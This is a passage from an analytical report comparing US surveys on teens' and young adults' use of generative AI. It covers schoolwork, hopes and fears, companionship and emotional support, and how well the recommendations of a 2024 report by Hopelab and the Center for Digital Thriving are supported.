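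Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey found similar overall use across racial groups, probably because its definition of AI was so broad. But 55% of Latino AI users and 53% of Black AI users used it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 44% of white AI users.

The gender gap had largely disappeared. Faverio and Sidoti found that 63% of boys and 64% of girls used chatbots, and McClain and colleagues found that both groups used them for much the same tasks.

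The 2025 survey also measured household income, which the NORC survey did not. It found that 56% of teens in households earning under $30,000 a year used chatbots, compared with 66% in households earning $75,000 or more. But the lower-income teens were nearly three times as likely to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (20% compared with 7%). In 2023, Black and Latinx young people were also more likely both to be unfamiliar with the tools and to use them heavily. Income may therefore explain part of the racial pattern in the NORC survey, but the survey's data can't show whether it does.

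## What did young people hope for, fear and want adults to know?

NORC asked all respondents whether generative AI would have a positive or negative impact on their own lives over the next ten years. The most common answer was both (41%), while 19% expected a mostly negative impact and 16% a mostly positive one. Another 8% expected neither, and 16% didn't know or had no opinion. The gap between pessimists and optimists is too small to show which view was more common among young people overall.

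LGBTQ+ young people were the most pessimistic. 9% expected generative AI to have a mostly positive impact and 28% a mostly negative one, compared with 18% and 17% of cisgender/straight young people. LGBTQ+ non-users were also more distrustful of AI, which makes this difference more believable. Women and girls were more likely than men and boys to expect a mostly negative impact (21% against 14%). If the sample had equal numbers of each, that gap is statistically significant only if the design effect is below about 2.8.

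Latinx (23%) and white (19%) young people expected a mostly negative impact more often than Black young people (12%). Black respondents were more often unsure (23%, compared with 14% of Latinx and 16% of white respondents). Teens and young adults differed only in how often they were unsure (20% of teens and 14% of young adults).

Later surveys found more optimism. In autumn 2025, McClain and colleagues found that 36% of teens expected AI to have a positive impact on them personally and 15% a negative one. Another 32% chose "equally positive and negative" and 17% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026). But Pew asked about AI in general and about the next 20 years. Its scale also included "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative", so a teen who expected mostly good and a little harm had less reason to choose the middle option than in 2023. This could explain the much higher positive share,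 but it should also have raised the negative share, which was slightly lower.

Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of ages 9 to 17 used answer options closer to those of 2023. In that survey, 26% expected mostly positive effects over the next few years and 14% expected mostly negative ones. Without the unsure respondents, the 2023 figures would be about 19% positive and 23% negative. Opinion probably became more favourable, although the 2026 sample was much younger. The growth in use may be part of the reason, since frequent users were more optimistic than others.

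### Hopes and worries in their own words

NORC followed this question with two open-ended ones. It asked the 57% of respondents who expected a mostly positive impact, or both positive and negative effects, what excited them most. It asked the 60% who expected a mostly negative impact, or both kinds, what worried them most. The 24% who expected neither or had no opinion were not asked either question.

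In its key findings, the report misleadingly attributes the hopes to people who expected "mostly positive" impacts and the worries to people who expected "mostly negative" ones. About seven in ten of the people eligible for each question had said they expected "both" positive and negative impacts from AI.

Young people hoped generative AI would give them access to information for school, work and everyday life. One young woman looked forward to "being able to get information faster and more efficiently", and others wanted help outlining essays or solving chemistry problems. Respondents also hoped it would support creativity, including by letting people without artistic skill make art. Others hoped for progress in science and medicine, such as telehealth and predicting health risks. One teen boy was excited about "how it will help us advance as humans".

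Some respondents worried about jobs, both in general and in fields such as art and journalism. One young woman thought AI "will outperform human tasks and there will be less jobs". Many respondents wrote that they feared AI "taking over", and some mentioned films such as *The Terminator*. Artists and their friends objected to companies "scraping people's work to make a profit without proper credit".

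Respondents feared fake videos of real people and "real news not being believed because of the prevalence of fake news". They also worried about privacy, including hacking, government control and AI "being able to read all of our data".

Some young people hoped for changes that others feared. A teen welcomed the chance for people to make art "without needing to pay someone who does have immense amounts of talent". A young artist feared this because companies might stop paying artists. Five of the six quotations in the passages on jobs and stolen work come from transgender or nonbinary young people. These worries may have been especially common among them, or the partners may have chosen the quotations to make sure their views were heard.

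The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners call job prospects "one of the largest worries", but they publish no counts for any theme, so readers can't tell whether more respondents worried about jobs than about privacy.

Pew did count its written answers in 2025. Among the 354 teens who expected AI to harm society, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity, 25% job losses and 13% misinformation. Overreliance is not one of the main worries in the 2024 report, though one respondent mentioned it. Only 2% of the 470 teens who expected AI to benefit society gave creativity as the main reason. NORC had asked what personally excited respondents, so this doesn't prove that creativity was a minor hope in 2023, but it shows that a list of themes reveals little about how common each one is.

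### What teens wanted adults to know

Teens' answers to the AI question in the SSRS survey ranged from "We love it!" to "very dangerous", and some said they didn't know how to use AI.

Cheating came up repeatedly. One girl wrote that teens "use it to cheat in school all the time", and another that "Not all kids use [AI] to cheat in school". Others described using AI to structure a paper before adding their own touches, or to make a personal learning plan. Suspicion of cheating can also harm innocent students. In the Center for Digital Thriving's *Ten Fresh Insights on Generative AI from Our Teen Advisors* (2025), a teen described a student who had to redo an essay she had written herself.

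Teens also asked AI questions they would not ask adults, for example about dating. One boy mentioned "questions teens are scared to ask their parents", and another said that adults wouldn't answer some questions anyway.

Some young people used AI for companionship and comfort. "That robot makes me feel important," one girl wrote. Another said that teens were lonely and that "real people are mean and judging sometimes and AI isn't". One boy concluded that parents should check in on their children and not tease them for what they confide.

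Teens used AI to create song lyrics, fan fiction, digital art and "crazy combinations of characters we can't draw". They also used it to change their own photos, sometimes for fun and sometimes to look prettier or older. They disagreed about the effect. One teen wrote that AI "helps some of us teens' self-esteem", while another wrote that it "lowers self-esteem".

In other answers, teens described serious harm to people, such as fake images and voices used for bullying, and imitating a parent's voice to give permission or to speak to another parent. Several mentioned sexual uses, including pornography and editing bodies in pictures. The partners acknowledge that they can't tell from the answers whether teens were watching AI pornography or making it.

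Teens asked adults for conflicting things. Some wrote "Monitor us" or suggested watching younger teens more closely, while others wanted adults to "trust us". One girl warned that teens "use AI to get around the rules that adults set for us". Teens disagreed less about whether adults should learn about AI before teaching their children.

Some summaries left out the partners' caution about how many teens these answers represent. The 2024 report says AI is a conversation partner for "some teens", but Hopelab's own summary says "many teens" describe it this way. Nagelhout similarly wrote that "many admitted" to cheating with AI.

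Another problem is that the question asked how "teens" use AI, so an answer could describe the writer, a friend or a rumour. Someone who had never used AI could still write that teens use it as a fake boyfriend. Asking about teens in general may have made it easier for respondents to mention embarrassing uses, but the answers are weak evidence of what they did themselves.

The NORC survey's list of purposes for using generative AI had no option for conversation, companionship or emotional support. Users could have written these in under "something else", which 8% of them chose, but the partners don't report what those users wrote. So there is no 2023 figure to compare with later surveys of companionship.

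Common Sense Media asked a similar question in its March 2026 survey and counted the answers. When asked what people their age know about AI that adults may not, 21% of respondents mentioned using it for school or homework, including to cheat, and 15% mentioned creating images, videos or other content.

### How many turn to AI for company or support?

The highest national figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17. Of these teens, 72% had used AI companions at least once and 52% used them at least a few times a month. The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. Character.AI and Replika were examples, but using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion also counted.

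This figure is weak evidence of how many teens looked to AI for comfort. In the same survey, only 33% of all teens used companions for social interaction or relationships, a category that included role-play and practising conversations, and 12% used them for emotional or mental health support. 46% viewed companions as a tool or program. Klein (2025) reported in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* that Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, wondered whether some teens had confused companions with the language models behind them.

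In Common Sense Media's survey of teens and AI companions, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent less. The press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), quotes the organization's chief executive, James Steyer, as saying that a generation is "replacing human connection with machines", but the results don't support that for most teens.

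McClain and colleagues asked directly about emotional support and also found that 12% of all teens, or 18% of chatbot users, had used chatbots for it. Sixteen percent of all teens had used chatbots for casual conversation, and the two groups may overlap.

Figures for young adults are higher. McBain, Cantor and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice by November 2025. The odds of use were about 3.7 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14, so including young adults raised the overall figure. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), about 20% of people aged 18 to 29 got emotional support from chatbots.

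"Mental health advice" is also broader than it sounds. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the research organisation RAND's announcement of the study, says it covered any advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Someone who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count. RAND reports a rise from 13.1% a year earlier, but the team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, took place in February and March 2025, only about nine months before. That survey asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, but not stressed, and adding such a common feeling could account for some of the increase.

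Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey used a still broader category, discussing feelings or personal problems with AI, which included 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all children surveyed. But when asked whom they would turn to first with such problems, 5% of all children chose a chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

| Survey | Date | Ages | What counted | Share of all surveyed |
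|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | Apr–May 2025 | 13–17 | Ever using AI companions | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Apr–May 2025 | 13–17 | Using companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2025 | 13–17 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from chatbots | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | Nov 2025 | 12–21 | Ever seeking chatbot advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
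| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | 18–29 | Getting emotional support from chatbots | 20% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |

The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, surveyed 5,500 students. Nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The students attended schools and districts enrolled in the charity's programmes, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so the result doesn't represent the whole country.

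The students who used AI when distressed also reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI use worsened their mental health or distressed students were more likely to turn to AI. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern. Among AI users, 45% of those who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely.

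### Why AI instead of people?

Robb and Mann come closest to measuring how common the "AI doesn't judge" theme from the SSRS answers is. When companion users chose up to three reasons for using companions, 14% (about 10% of all teens) picked "They don't judge me". More chose entertainment (30%) or curiosity about the technology (28%).

Hopelab and the Center returned to the theme in Hopelab's July 2026 memo, *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI*. That spring, they had spoken with 30 people aged 14 to 22, 19 in focus groups and 11 in individual interviews. All 11 interviewees used AI for emotional support, but some focus group participants didn't.

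Participants turned to AI because they didn't want to burden friends, feared judgement, felt that it understood them, or needed help immediately, even at four in the morning. Some also wanted a neutral opinion on a conflict or more detailed advice than their parents gave. But several saw drawbacks. One became irritated when friends didn't reply as quickly as a chatbot, and a teen girl said AI "agrees with whatever you want to hear".

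The memo adds to the 2024 finding about judgement by reporting that participants also wanted control over who knew their secrets, and trusted a chatbot not to use those secrets against them. One said, "You can just delete a ChatGPT log". Hopelab and the Center point out that companies can suffer data breaches and have their own reasons to use the data. In 2023, 22% of non-users gave privacy as a reason to avoid AI, but for some participants in the 2026 conversations, privacy from friends and family was a reason to use it. Consistent with this, McBain and colleagues found that 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody.

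### What the partners recommended

The 2024 report ends with advice to several groups. The table matches the main recommendations to the findings that could support them.

| For | Recommendation | Supporting finding |
|---|---|---|
| Educators | Teach ethical use and help students distinguish support from cheating | 46% of users got help with schoolwork; SSRS answers described both kinds of use |
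| Educators | Address privacy, accuracy and bias | 22% of non-users cited privacy and 17% inaccuracy or bias |
| Parents and other adults | Learn the tools and welcome awkward questions without judging | SSRS answers about unasked questions, loneliness and adults' lack of knowledge |
| Designers | Make AI search safe, reliable and transparent | 53% of users got information from AI |
| Designers | Take account of identity, self-control and social sensitivity | SSRS answers on self-presentation; no finding on self-control |
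| Designers | Limit harmful content on body image and self-harm, and inaccurate mental health advice | SSRS answers on self-image; no finding on self-harm or the quality of advice |
| Policymakers | Develop policy with young people, especially LGBTQ+ youth and youth of colour | Group differences in use and expectations; no question about wanting such a role |
| Research funders | Provide money faster and start large, long-term studies earlier | None; the argument rests on the speed of change in AI |

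Most of the advice has some basis in the young people's answers, but knowing that they use AI for something doesn't show what would help them. Neither survey tested a lesson, a design or a policy.

The 2024 report asked designers to make chat tools suit young people's development. A year later, Common Sense Media took a stricter position on AI companions. Robb and Mann recommended that nobody under 18 use them, mainly because they had produced sexual material and dangerous advice in the organization's own tests.

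The 2024 recommendations also leave out some of the most concrete harms teens described. They contain no specific advice on imitated voices, sexual images or bullying with fake images. Job losses appear only in a list of concerns that policymakers should acknowledge, and the partners propose nothing to prevent them or to protect artists' work.
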